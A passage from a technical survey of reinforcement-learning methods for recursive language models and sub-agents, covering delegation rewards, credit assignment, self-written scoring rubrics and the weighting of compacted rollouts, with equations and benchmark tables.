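The last row means that the number of steps can grow exponentially with the length of the context. In one proof, the model finds what a computer's memory cell contained after step *t* by making sub-calls for the contents of a few cells after step *t* − 1. Those sub-calls make their own sub-calls for step *t* − 2, and so on back to the start. Each context needs only the original input, the step number, the cell's position and a few answers. A step number of up to a million takes only 20 binary digits, so the context can stay short even when the computation is very long.

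Achieving this saving can make the stack as deep as the computation is long, and the model may have to answer the same question many times unless something stores earlier answers. The theorem also requires each context to have room for the input, so it doesn't cover the RLM's main purpose, handling inputs that don't fit. It shows what a model with suitable weights could compute, but not that training would find those weights.

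The second row of the table implies that Context-Folding, with its single level of branches, cannot, in principle, compute more than a system that keeps summarizing its context. Yang and colleagues also place RLMs among the shallow systems. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab disagree and consider an RLM at depth 1 to be as expressive as a deeper one. The two positions are compatible if Python variables don't count toward the memory limit. The proof for a fixed number of levels assumes that each call, including its controlling software, stores only about *S* symbols, but a Python session can hold far more than the model's context.

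Yang and colleagues trained small models to reproduce complete searches for winning moves in Go on a 4 × 4 board. The recursive model learned to predict the next text in every call from that call's own context, so its training included the sub-calls' text, unlike the training of RLM-Qwen3-8B. On searches longer than those in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5% exactly, compared with 1.0% for an identical model that kept everything in one context and 5.6% for one that could erase earlier work and keep summaries.

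### The same computation with different views

Recursion could help simply because it keeps contexts short. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, test whether hiding the rest of a computation also changes what a model learns. They use arithmetic expressions in which only the last digit counts, such as

$$\text{add}(\text{square}(\text{double}(2)),\ 1)$$

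Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The researchers record the entire computation, including all calls and returns, as one complete sequence *x*. One model learns to predict each next token from everything in *x* so far. The recursive model learns to predict the same tokens from the same computations, but sees only the context of the current call. If Π(*x*) selects that context and *g* is the rule for choosing the next token, then the correct token is

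$$f(x) = g(\Pi(x))$$

In the terms of the MATPO derivation, both models have the same tokens, and only the visible contexts differ. The training uses no rewards, so differences in the results can't come from how a method divides credit.

On new examples of the same kind, hiding the other contexts should make little difference. A model that sees everything can work out which call is active and then apply the same rule. For learners that choose the shortest rule that fits the training data, Yang and colleagues prove these limits on the error rate, which hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

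$$\text{error}_{\text{recursive}} \le \frac{\ell \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}, \qquad \text{error}_{\text{full view}} \le \frac{(C\ell + C_0)\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}$$

Here *m* is the number of training sequences, ℓ is the length of the correct rule in bits, and *C* and *C*<sub>0</sub> are constants that don't depend on the task. A model that sees everything needs more data by at most a roughly constant factor. In the experiments, the recursive model learned from fewer examples, but the model that sees everything caught up, and both became nearly perfect.

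The difference appeared on longer computations. The models were trained on computations of up to 595 tokens, and the table shows their accuracy on held-out computations.

| Length compared with the training limit | Recursive view | Full view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

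Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. The recursive model's accuracy dropped clearly only on the longest computations, where some individual contexts were also longer than any in its training data.

Yang and colleagues suspected that the model with the full view had learned shortcuts. To check, they built training data in which a number returned deep inside the computation always matched the final answer. When they broke this link in testing, the model with the full view was right only 7.0% of the time and gave that number 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which couldn't see the number while working on the final answer, was right 87.3% of the time. Across six such tests, the recursive model scored between 86.0% and 99.7%, and the model with the full view scored between 0.3% and 14.7%.

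These tests favor the recursive model by design, because the misleading clue is always in the part it can't see. Each call's context also contains everything the call needs. Real subtasks often depend on information outside that context, such as an earlier sub-call's result, which a Context-Folding branch can read but a strictly isolated sub-call can't.

### One language model or many agents

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab explain the name in the notes to their code release, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, by defining a language model as "a probabilistic mapping from text to text". By this definition, the whole RLM system is one language model, because it takes a text prompt and returns a text answer. A programmer can therefore use it in place of an ordinary model without dealing with the sub-calls.

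But the definition also fits MATPO's planner and workers, or any other team of agents that takes in text and returns text. It covers only the system's input and output, so it doesn't settle whether there are agents inside.

Whether it makes sense to call the sub-calls agents depends on how much they can do. At depth 1, a sub-call answers one request and has no tools, so it is more like a function than an agent, though Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab call even these sub-calls "sub-agents". At greater depths, each sub-call has its own Python session, works in rounds and decides when to ask for help. The complete system can also serve as a single agent, as in Prime Intellect's *Prime Agent*, a coding agent built around the RLM.

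In their formal work, Yang, Srebro and Li treat the number of roles as a notational choice. They describe a system in which a prover proposes proofs, a verifier checks them, and each can call the other. A single controller could do both jobs if its input included a tag for the current role. MATPO's system prompts serve as this tag.

Even if the whole RLM is one model, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab train almost only the main thread, as if it were a single agent using another language model as a tool. This works well as long as the tool already performs its task well. If a sub-call keeps misclassifying questions, this training can teach the main thread to ask differently or check the replies, but it gives the sub-call no direct signal to classify them correctly.

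## Recursive Agent Optimization: every call scored on its own task

Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO) trains sub-calls directly and scores each one on how well it did its own task. Gandhi and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon published the method in May 2026 and revised the paper in October. One set of weights produces every call, as in MATPO and Context-Folding. But each call has its own task, trajectory and reward, so RAO comes closer than the methods above to training sub-calls as agents with their own episodes.

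### A tree of tasks

As in an RLM, the model works in a Python session and starts sub-calls from its code. A parent can start several children at once, or wait for one child's result before writing the next child's goal. Children can start their own children, so a rollout forms a tree with the main thread at the top. The software limits the depth of the tree and the number of steps each call can take.

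Gandhi and colleagues built a crafting game, TextCraft-Synth, to study this in a controlled setting. The model must make a target item from ingredients, many of which it must first make from other ingredients. A parent call can delegate making an ingredient to a child call by naming the item and the quantity. All calls share one inventory, so a child passes on its results mostly as finished items, along with a return message. A program can check exactly whether the child made the requested item and quantity.

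### What one call earns

If *s<sub>v</sub>* is the success of call *v* on its own task, from 0 to 1, and *C*(*v*) is the set of its immediate children, the call's reward is

$$R_v = s_v + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C(v)|} \sum_{c \in C(v)} s_c$$

The second term is the *delegation bonus*, which is the children's success rate multiplied by a weight λ. A call without children gets no bonus. If λ is 0.4 and two of a parent's three children succeed, the bonus is 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.27. The parent's total reward is then 1.27 if it completes its own task and 0.27 if it fails. Each child gets 1 or 0 for its own task, plus a bonus if it had children.

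Gandhi and colleagues based the bonus on the success rate of sub-calls, not the number that succeed, to avoid directly rewarding the model for starting extra ones. A call whose ten sub-calls all succeed gets no larger a bonus than a call whose only sub-call succeeds.

A parent can still get the full bonus by starting one trivial child, so the bonus is safest as a temporary aid for models that rarely delegate. Gandhi and colleagues used it on only one of their three main benchmarks. They set λ to 0 on the other two, where the untrained model already delegated well enough to learn without the bonus.

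The success score can come from an exact check or a language model judge. If neither is available, RAO can score every sub-call by the main thread's success. With λ at 0, all calls in a rollout then share one advantage, and RAO becomes a form of broadcasting, apart from the weighting described below. The local checks therefore distinguish RAO from MATPO.

### One baseline for the whole tree

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, but two rollouts rarely contain the same subtasks, because the model invents them as it goes. RAO avoids the problem by comparing every call with the main threads of the other rollouts. For a call in rollout *g* out of *G* rollouts of the same user task, the advantage is

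$$A_v = R_v - b_{-g}, \qquad b_{-g} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{g' \ne g} R_{\text{main}}^{(g')}$$

Suppose the model attempts the bridge question five times, without a delegation bonus. In one rollout, A returns the wrong year, B returns the right one and the final answer is correct. Two of the other four attempts are correct, so the baseline is 0.5. The main thread and B each get +0.5, and A gets −0.5.

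With RAO, the model can also learn from tasks it always fails. If all five attempts at a question are wrong, GRPO gives every token an advantage of zero. Under RAO the baseline is 0, so any sub-call that completed its own task gets an advantage of +1. Gandhi and colleagues compare this to a curriculum, since subtasks are often easier than the task they came from and the model can learn them first.

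The shared baseline fits some sub-calls poorly. If the other main threads all succeed, the baseline is 1, and a sub-call that solves a very hard subtask gets an advantage of 0. The bonus can make this worse. At λ = 0.4, a main thread can earn up to 1.4, but a sub-call without children can earn at most 1. If the other main threads all earned 1.4, a perfect sub-call would get an advantage of −0.4, and training would discourage what it did. This is unlikely on the benchmark that used the bonus, where the trained model averaged only 0.32.

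Gandhi and colleagues prove that subtracting this baseline does not change the average update, so a poor baseline only adds noise. The baseline depends only on other, independently sampled rollouts, so the argument about constant baselines from the MATPO derivation also applies to sub-calls.

Deep trees create another problem, because sub-calls can greatly outnumber main threads. RAO divides each trajectory's weight by the number of trajectories at its depth, then rescales the weights to keep their total the same. In a batch with 128 main threads, 384 children and 768 grandchildren, main threads make up 10% of the 1,280 trajectories. RAO gives each main thread a weight of 3.33, each child 1.11 and each grandchild 0.56, so every level has a total weight of about 427.

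### Credit that the update leaves out

RAO's stated objective covers the rewards of calls at every depth, but the update printed in the paper multiplies each call's log-probability gradient only by that call's own advantage. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, proved a general rule that shows what is missing. To increase the total of several rewards, training must multiply the gradient for each choice by the sum of all the rewards that the choice can influence. For a tree of calls, the rule gives

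$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v R_v\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v \nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau_v) \sum_{u \,\in\, I(v)} R_u\Big]$$

Here τ<sub>*v*</sub> is the text call *v* wrote, and *I*(*v*) contains *v* itself and every other call whose reward *v* can influence.

In the bridge example, the main thread decides what A and B have to find. A vague assignment makes a child more likely to fail, so the main thread influences all three rewards. A's message can also change the final answer, so A influences the main thread's reward as well as its own. If A and B run in parallel, neither influences the other. The gradient of the total is therefore the average of

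$$(R_M + R_A + R_B)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau_M) + (R_A + R_M)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau_A) + (R_B + R_M)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau_B)$$

where *M* is the main thread. RAO without a bonus keeps only *R<sub>M</sub>* in the first bracket, *R<sub>A</sub>* in the second and *R<sub>B</sub>* in the third. (RAO's objective averages the rewards at each depth instead of adding them, which changes the size of the missing terms but does not remove them.)

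The next table shows the number that multiplies each call's gradient in the rollout where only A fails, before baselines and depth weights.

| Update | Main thread | Sub-call A | Sub-call B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAO as printed, no bonus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RAO as printed, λ = 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Full gradient for the sum of all three rewards | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Full gradient for the final answer alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

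The delegation bonus gives a parent part of the missing credit, but only for its immediate children's success. A main thread whose plan determines what its grandchildren have to do gets no direct credit for their success. The proof about the baseline doesn't address this gap, since it only compares the update with and without a baseline.

Broadcasting a single outcome reward avoids this gap, as the MATPO derivation showed, although it also credits A's mistake. RAO gives each call a less noisy signal, but optimizing that signal does not necessarily maximize success on the user's task.

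Adding all the missing credit back could do harm, because a main thread credited with the sum of its children's rewards could get more reward by starting many easy sub-calls. Gandhi and colleagues based the bonus on a success rate to avoid this incentive. With no bonus, an easy subtask raises a parent's reward only if it helps with the parent's own task.

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) proposed a hierarchy of managers and sub-managers that follows a principle called "reward hiding". A manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out its instructions, even if those instructions do not serve the level above the manager. RAO does the same when it rewards a child for finding a date that the main thread never needed.

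*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) gives an example in which such local rewards lead to a worse result. A robot has to leave a room and reach a goal in the next room in as few moves as possible. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower door. If the robot starts 3 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower, a subtask that rewards only leaving the room quickly sends it through the lower door, for a total of 8 moves instead of 5.

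Dietterich calls a solution *recursively optimal* if every subtask is solved as well as possible given how its own subtasks are solved. It is *hierarchically optimal* if no other solution that fits the same division into subtasks does better overall. The robot's route is only recursively optimal. Scoring the exits at −2 and −6 would fix it, but someone would have to know those values beforehand. The advantage of recursive optimality is that a system can learn to solve each subtask without considering the context, then reuse the solution elsewhere.

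A sub-call can make the robot's mistake too. If both bridges opened in 1932, the main thread needs the months. But if a sub-call is asked only for the year and earns full reward for "1932", its reward doesn't encourage it to report the month it found on the page. With a shared outcome reward, rollouts that happened to include the month would succeed more often, so training would gradually favor including it.

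### Own rewards compared with a shared reward

Gandhi and colleagues compared rewarding every call for its own task with giving every sub-call the main thread's reward. They trained RAO both ways, with and without depth weighting, for 100 steps on medium-difficulty crafting tasks. The table gives the success rate of each version in evaluation.

| Reward for sub-calls | With depth weighting | Without |
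|---|---|---|
| Success on their own task | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Main thread's reward | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Scoring each call on its own task raised success by 10 points with depth weighting and 14 without it. Depth weighting, which only sets how much each level counts, made a larger difference, 14 points with own-task scoring and 18 without it. Someone comparing two published methods could therefore easily mistake an effect of weighting for an effect of separate rewards.

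The result comes from one synthetic task that suits local rewards unusually well. A program checks every subtask without error, and when a parent call requests the right ingredient, receiving it nearly always helps the parent's own task. Training also lasted only 100 steps, so the experiment measures learning speed more than eventual performance.

A comparison on real web research found a smaller difference. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, present LEAD-RL, in which sub-agents start from the main agent's advantage and a judge decides whether they keep it. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, sees the correct answer to the user's question, the sub-agent's assignment, its report and the evidence its tools returned. It rates the report as helpful, neutral or harmful, and the sub-agent's advantage becomes

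$$g(c, A) = \begin{cases}\max(A, 0) & \text{helpful}\\ A & \text{neutral}\\ \min(A, 0) & \text{harmful}\end{cases}$$

The method then scales the result so that rollouts with many sub-agents don't dominate the update. If the judge considers A's wrong year harmful, A gets an advantage of zero in a successful rollout, so training no longer reinforces the error. RAO would discourage it. A helpful report in a failed rollout also gets an advantage of zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. The judge also rates how useful a report is for the user's question, so completing a pointless assignment doesn't count as helpful.

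Wu and colleagues trained Ling-3-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, and tested it on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard questions for web research.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (starting point) | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% |
| Main agent only, sub-agents frozen | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% |
| Both, shared advantage | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% |
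| Both, advantage adjusted by the judge | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% |

The adjusted version answered about 32 more of the benchmark's 1,266 questions than the version with a shared advantage. More than half of that difference is because sharing the advantage made the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. The adjusted version improved on the starting model by about one percentage point, which could be chance. The change in the reports is clearer, although the judge's ratings also influenced the training. With a shared advantage, sub-agents wrote fewer helpful reports and more harmful ones than at the start, as one would expect if the final answer is often weak evidence of any particular report's quality.

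### Results against single agents

Gandhi and colleagues compared RAO on three benchmarks with a single agent that they also trained with reinforcement learning. These comparisons test whether trained recursion is useful but can't separate the effect of local rewards from the effect of having sub-calls. The times in the table are averages over tasks on which both agents had some success.

| Benchmark | Single agent | RAO | Time, single agent | Time, RAO |
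|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, all tasks | 73% | 96% | 35.7 s | 19.8 s |
| TextCraft-Synth, hard tasks | 20% | 88% | 180.0 s | 73.3 s |
| Oolong-Real, average score | 0.203 | 0.320 | 12.6 s | 175.4 s |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 13.3 s | 233.0 s |

For the crafting game, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained only on medium tasks, which need 4 to 6 levels of crafting, while hard tasks need 7 to 9. Both agents in the table had a context window of 256,000 tokens in testing, enough for any task, so RAO's advantage did not depend on the single agent running out of space. With a window of 8,000 tokens in both training and testing, the single agent fell to 24% overall while RAO still reached 95%.

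The single agent solved 48% of the hard tasks at least once in 25 attempts, which still did not close the gap. On the hard tasks both agents solved, RAO processed about 1.2 million tokens, compared with 8.6 million for the single agent, because no call had to reread a long history. Caching can avoid most of that rereading, so the difference in cost would be smaller than the difference in tokens.

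Oolong-Real consists of questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. The transcripts contain at least 55,000 tokens, but the training service allowed only 32,000 tokens of context, so the single agent learned to search the text with simple patterns, which was fast but often gave wrong answers. The RAO model learned to split the transcript among sub-calls that read it. Between training steps 40 and 80, it briefly switched to printing the whole transcript in the main thread, which filled its context, and then went back to delegating.

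DeepDive consists of web-research questions in which each search depends on the result of the one before. RAO ran only 1.6% of its sub-calls in parallel there, compared with 83.9% in the crafting game. On questions that both agents solved, RAO took about 18 times as long as the other agent and used 28 times as many tokens. RAO scored 40% and the other agent 24%, but the test had only 50 questions, so the difference is eight answers.

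Training a model to use recursion may not be worthwhile for easy tasks. Gandhi and colleagues trained models to answer questions that require finding a single email. The agent trained with RAO learned faster at first, but the single agent caught up. Yuan and colleagues, using existing models, likewise found that greater recursion depth did not reliably help.

### Scoring criteria written before the sub-call runs

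Exact checks exist only for tasks like the crafting game. On Oolong-Real and DeepDive, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge every sub-call, which becomes expensive in large trees. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes SERA, a method that trains the model to do most of this judging itself.

Before a parent starts a child, it writes a *rubric*, a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. The software then freezes the rubric so the parent can't adjust it to fit what the child produces. After the child finishes, another run of the same model decides whether the child completed its subtask and scores each criterion from 0 to 1. The child's reward is the weighted average of these scores, or 0 if the subtask is incomplete.

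For sub-call B, the main thread might weight stating the year the bridge opened to traffic at 0.6 and naming a reliable source at 0.4. If B states the year but cites a source that only half satisfies the second criterion, it earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. SERA subtracts the same kind of baseline as RAO, and the main thread's reward still comes from an outside check of the final result.

Because the same weights write the rubrics and do the work, training the rubrics on the task reward could raise the scores without improving the work. Lyu and colleagues therefore train rubric writing on outside checks. At a point where a parent delegates, the software copies the state of the environment and runs eight attempts at the same subtask. A program or an outside judge labels each attempt a success or a failure. The model then learns to write rubrics that minimize

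$$L = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P} \max\big(0,\ \delta - s_i + s_j\big)$$

where *P* contains every pair of a successful attempt *i* and a failed attempt *j*, *s* is the score under the rubric, and δ is the margin by which successes should score higher. With a margin of 0.2, a success at 0.8 and a failure at 0.7 give a loss of 0.1. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 0.3. Running several attempts at one subtask also provides the matched comparison that RAO's baseline lacks, though SERA uses it only to train the rubrics.

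Lyu and colleagues compared SERA with RAO on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, a cooking game in which several calls share a kitchen. If one call takes the only knife, the others have to wait, so a call can complete its own subtask while obstructing the others. Each version started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and was trained for the same number of updates. The table gives average success over three runs.

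| Method | Reward for sub-calls | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAO | Outside check, pass or fail | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| RAO with rubric training added | Outside check, pass or fail | 72.5% | 45.6% |
| SERA, untrained rubrics | Model's own rubric score | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| SERA, trained rubrics | Model's own rubric score | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| SERA, trained rubrics and delegation reward | Model's own rubric score | 74.3% | 65.1% |

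The full method beat RAO by 5.4 points on the crafting game and 13.1 on the cooking game. On the cooking game, untrained rubrics gave no improvement, while the outside labels made a large difference. Lyu and colleagues also tried adding a reward for rubrics that spread the scores of different attempts widely. This lowered success on the crafting game from 74.8% to 65.8%, because a rubric can spread scores widely and still rank failures above successes.

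SERA needed about 36,000 calls to the outside judge on the cooking game, compared with RAO's 148,000. But training time rose from 13 hours to 24, partly because of the extra attempts for rubric training.

The ranking loss could allow failed attempts to be rewarded, because it depends only on the gap between the scores of successes and failures. With a margin of 0.2, a rubric that gives successes 1.0 and failures 0.8 has no loss. If the baseline is 0.5, the failed attempts get an advantage of +0.3. The rule that incomplete subtasks score 0 reduces this risk, but the model decides which subtasks are complete. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores could drift away from real success, and they have tested the method only on a small model in two synthetic games.

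The delegation reward in the last row provides some of the credit that RAO leaves out. If the whole task succeeds, SERA rewards each decision to delegate according to the share of the tree's *leaves* (calls without children) that lie below it. Suppose the main thread delegates to A and B, and A splits its work among three children. The tree has four leaves, so the decision to start A gets a reward of 3/4 and the decision to start B gets 1/4. If the task fails, both get zero.

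This reward applies only to the text in which a parent states the child's goal. It raised success on the hardest cooking tasks from 5.4% to 22.9%, but did not help on the crafting game, whose subtasks interfere with each other much less. The reward also counts calls without measuring their value. If A splits its work among six children instead of three, the decision to start A receives a reward of 6/7, whether or not the extra children were useful.

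## Rollouts cut by summaries: what happens when pieces count as separate samples

Recursive Agent Optimization and SERA give each sub-call its own reward, and must also set how much each sub-call counts in the update. Compaction, in which a model replaces its long context with a summary and continues, isolates the counting question because nothing is delegated. Researchers rarely describe the result as a second agent, but the training software still receives several pieces of text, which it can count as one sample or several.

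### Why one rollout becomes several samples

To train the model on the contexts it actually had, the software has to cut a compacted rollout at each deletion and rebuild every piece with its own starting context. *Memory as Action* (Zhang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using an agent that deletes chosen records from its context and writes a note in their place. The model wrote some of the remaining text while the deleted records were still in its context. If the software stored the rollout as one long text and hid those records, information from them would still leak through the remaining text, because the model's internal calculations for each token carry information from everything before it.

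*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) describes a simpler case. Its web-research agent works until its context is nearly full. A separate model then summarizes the history, and the agent continues from the user's question and the summary. A rollout with *K* summaries becomes *K* + 1 pieces, and the paper calls each piece a training "episode".

The pieces are not episodes in the sense of having separate rewards. The only reward depends on the final answer, and the training method, ReSum-GRPO, broadcasts the rollout's GRPO advantage to every piece. It maximizes

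$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{g} n_g}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}\min\big(\rho_{g,i}\hat{A}_g,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{g,i})\,\hat{A}_g\big)\right]$$

where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of pieces in rollout *g*, ρ<sub>*g,i*</sub> is the probability ratio for piece *i*, and Â<sub>*g*</sub> is the rollout's advantage. The fraction at the front divides by the total number of pieces, so every piece counts as one sample.

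Wu and colleagues trained three WebSailor agents with a 32,000-token context limit on 1,000 questions. The table shows their average accuracy, in percent, over three sets of research questions.

| Training | Summaries in testing | 3B model | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | no | 12.4 | 16.9 | 27.2 |
| No reinforcement learning | yes | 18.6 | 22.2 | 29.1 |
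| GRPO without summaries | yes | 21.4 | 23.7 | 30.9 |
| ReSum-GRPO | yes | 22.5 | 27.3 | 33.4 |

Training with summaries scored 1.1 to 3.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO when both agents could use summaries in testing. Broadcasting to every piece therefore worked reasonably well here, but the comparison doesn't include other ways of weighting the pieces.

### How cutting a rollout changes the weights

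The weights work out the same way whether summaries or sub-calls separate the pieces, so we can reuse the bridge rollout as an example. Its main thread has 100 tokens, A has 300 and B has 600. If the software averages over the whole rollout, each token has a weight of 1/1,000.

If the software averages within each piece first and then over the three pieces, a main-thread token gets a weight of 1/3 × 1/100 = 1/300, a token of A gets 1/900 and a token of B gets 1/1,800. Each main-thread token then counts six times as much as each token of B. The main thread's share of the update rises from 10% to a third, and B's falls from 60% to a third.

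Cutting also changes how much each rollout counts. If one rollout in a batch of eight is cut into five pieces and the other seven stay whole, the batch has 12 pieces. When all pieces count equally, the cut rollout's share rises from 1/8 to 5/12, and each other rollout's share falls from 1/8 to 1/12.

Counting pieces as separate samples can skew the whole update. Suppose four of the eight rollouts succeed with an advantage of +1 and four fail with −1. If each rollout has equal weight, the advantages average to zero. If the rollout cut into five pieces is one of the failures, the average over pieces is (4 − 3 − 5)/12 = −1/3, so the update puts more weight on discouraging failures than on reinforcing successes. This skew is likely in practice because hard attempts run long. On BrowseComp, Wu and colleagues found that failed attempts by their 7-billion-parameter agent used far more tokens than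 successful ones.

The next table compares four ways of averaging.

| How the software averages | Share of the rollout with five pieces | Weight of a main-thread token compared with a token of B |
|---|---|---|
| Within each piece, then over all pieces in the batch | 5/12 | 6 times |
| Within each piece, then over the rollout's pieces, then over rollouts | 1/8 | 6 times |
| Over all tokens in the rollout, then over rollouts | 1/8 | equal |
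| Over all tokens in the batch | its share of the tokens | equal |

With the last two rules, a rollout has the same weight however many times the software cuts it. FoldGRPO averages over all tokens, so cutting alone doesn't change a rollout's weight, but a long rollout still counts for more. If all 12 pieces were equally long, the rollout with five pieces would again have a share of 5/12, but because of its length rather than the cuts.

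Selecting a fixed number of pieces is another way to limit the effect. Zhang and colleagues make five attempts at each question and train on 12 pieces in total, taking them from the attempts in turn. If one attempt has 12 pieces and the other four have three each, the long attempt provides half of the 24 available pieces but only two or three of the 12 selected.

### Which average to subtract

The baseline has the same problem. Suppose a model attempts a question twice, succeeding in a rollout with two pieces and failing in one with six. The mean reward is 0.5 over rollouts but 2/8 = 0.25 over pieces, and the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to about 0.43. Together, these changes raise the success's advantage from +1 to +1.73 and move the failure's from −1 to −0.58.

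The MATPO derivation showed that subtracting a fixed baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, but it assumes that each token's weight is fixed. If a token's weight depends on how many pieces the model goes on to produce, the baseline terms no longer cancel, and the choice of baseline can change what the model learns on average. ReSum-GRPO has this problem because it computes its mean over rollouts but then weights them by their number of pieces.

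Even a mean over rollouts doesn't account for some pieces starting from a much better summary than others. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a *critic*, a second model that estimates the expected reward from each context. A piece that starts from a poor summary can then have a lower baseline than one that starts from a good summary. Using a critic also removes the need for a group of attempts at the same task, so the software doesn't have to wait for the slowest attempt.

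Li and colleagues also correct an error in timing. Their method gives a token less credit for the final reward the further it is from the end of the rollout. If the software handles each piece separately and places the reward at the end of each one, early tokens seem much closer to the result than they were. The correction multiplies the advantage by

$$\lambda^{N_{\text{after}}}$$

where *N*<sub>after</sub> is the number of trained tokens in later pieces, and λ is slightly below 1. Suppose a run of 1,000 tokens has consecutive pieces of 100, 300 and 600 tokens. Their formula for λ, applied to 1,000 tokens, gives 1 − 1/1,500. The first piece has 900 tokens after it, so its advantage shrinks to about 55% of what it would otherwise be. The correction is approximate, because an exact one would require the software to process the pieces in sequence.

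With these changes, GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.4% of 200 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 59.8% for the starting model with compaction. These figures measure the whole training method, not the corrections alone. Z.ai used the method to train its open model GLM-5.2.

### When a model stops making summaries

Counting pieces as separate samples can make training fail as well as slow it down. In *Traverse* (September 2026), Ma, Aster and colleagues describe a training failure they call "Seal Collapse". Their web-research agent decides when to use a tool, Seal Memory, that writes a summary and resets the context. The researchers first trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a stronger one, then compared three kinds of reinforcement learning that all based the main reward on the final answer.

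The table shows accuracy on 185 BrowseComp questions, averaged over three attempts, and scores on WideSearch, where an agent must collect many facts into a table.

| Training | BrowseComp questions | WideSearch, complete rows | WideSearch, single items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.4 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| All pieces, equal weight per piece | 51.7 | 46.3 | 66.2 |
| All pieces, each weighted by 1/*K* | 57.8 | 40.1 | 59.5 |
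| Last piece only | 65.2 | 49.7 | 71.1 |

When all pieces had equal weight, the agent improved at first. It then sealed its memory later and later, until it hardly did so at all, and many more attempts ended at the hard context limit.

Ma and colleagues give two reasons for the instability. First, rollouts with more pieces get more weight. If one of *N* rollouts has *K* pieces and the others have one each, that rollout supplies *K* of the batch's *K* + *N* − 1 samples. Second, broadcasting gives early pieces credit or blame they may not deserve. For example, a successful attempt may have recovered only after its last summary removed misleading evidence, and a failed one may have gathered the right evidence early and then chosen the wrong answer.

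Broadcasting may lead to fewer summaries because of how the rollout is divided. Every piece except the last ends with a call to Seal Memory, so a failed attempt with six pieces contains five such calls. Broadcasting discourages all five, including any that kept the attempt going when its context was nearly full. Ma and colleagues don't test this explanation separately. It would also help explain why ReSum-GRPO didn't fail in this way, since its software triggers the summaries and the agent can't avoid them.

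Weighting each piece by 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of pieces in its rollout, gives all rollouts the same total weight. This recovered most of the drop in BrowseComp scores but gave the worst WideSearch scores. Training accuracy began to fall around step 20. The agent then used Seal Memory more often and earlier, and repeated the same searches. Unequal rollout weights were therefore not the only problem. The correction also leaves tokens in short pieces with more weight than tokens in long ones, as in the second row of the table of averaging rules.

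Training only the last piece was stable, and it taught the agent something about summaries even though the update skips every piece that ends in a successful call to Seal Memory. The agent can learn to seal from what happens when it doesn't. If it keeps searching until the context overflows, the overflowing piece is the last one, and training discourages the choices that led there. The probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1, so making those choices less likely leaves more probability for sealing. But the agent gets no direct training in what a good summary should contain.

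In effect, this method treats all earlier pieces as part of the environment. The full gradient has a term for every piece, so the update leaves out the terms for the earlier ones. Ma and colleagues accept this omission to get a less noisy signal, and in their experiment the benefit outweighed the loss.

### Weighting pieces by their length

*Glasseek*, an October 2026 project, keeps all the search pieces and corrects their weights. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, multiply the advantage of each piece by its share of the rollout's trained tokens:

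$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \frac{L_{i,k}}{L_i}\hat{A}_i$$

Here *L<sub>i,k</sub>* is the number of trained tokens in piece *k* of rollout *i*, and *L<sub>i</sub>* is the number in the whole rollout. In a bridge rollout with an advantage of +1, the main thread would get +0.1, A +0.3 and B +0.6. The software then averages within each piece, dividing by 100, 300 and 600, so every token gets a weight of 1/1,000.

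The position of a cut still affects which tokens the software clips together. The method builds on GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one average probability ratio for a whole sequence, but Pang and colleagues compute that ratio separately for each piece. The same model writes the summaries, but the update skips their tokens.

The next table shows accuracy, in percent, for a 9-billion-parameter model. Seal-0 is a benchmark of questions with noisy or conflicting search results, and is unrelated to the Seal Memory tool.

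| Training | BrowseComp subset | BrowseComp-ZH | Seal-0 | xbench | GAIA-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.5 | 59.5 | 34.2 | 44.0 | 63.1 |
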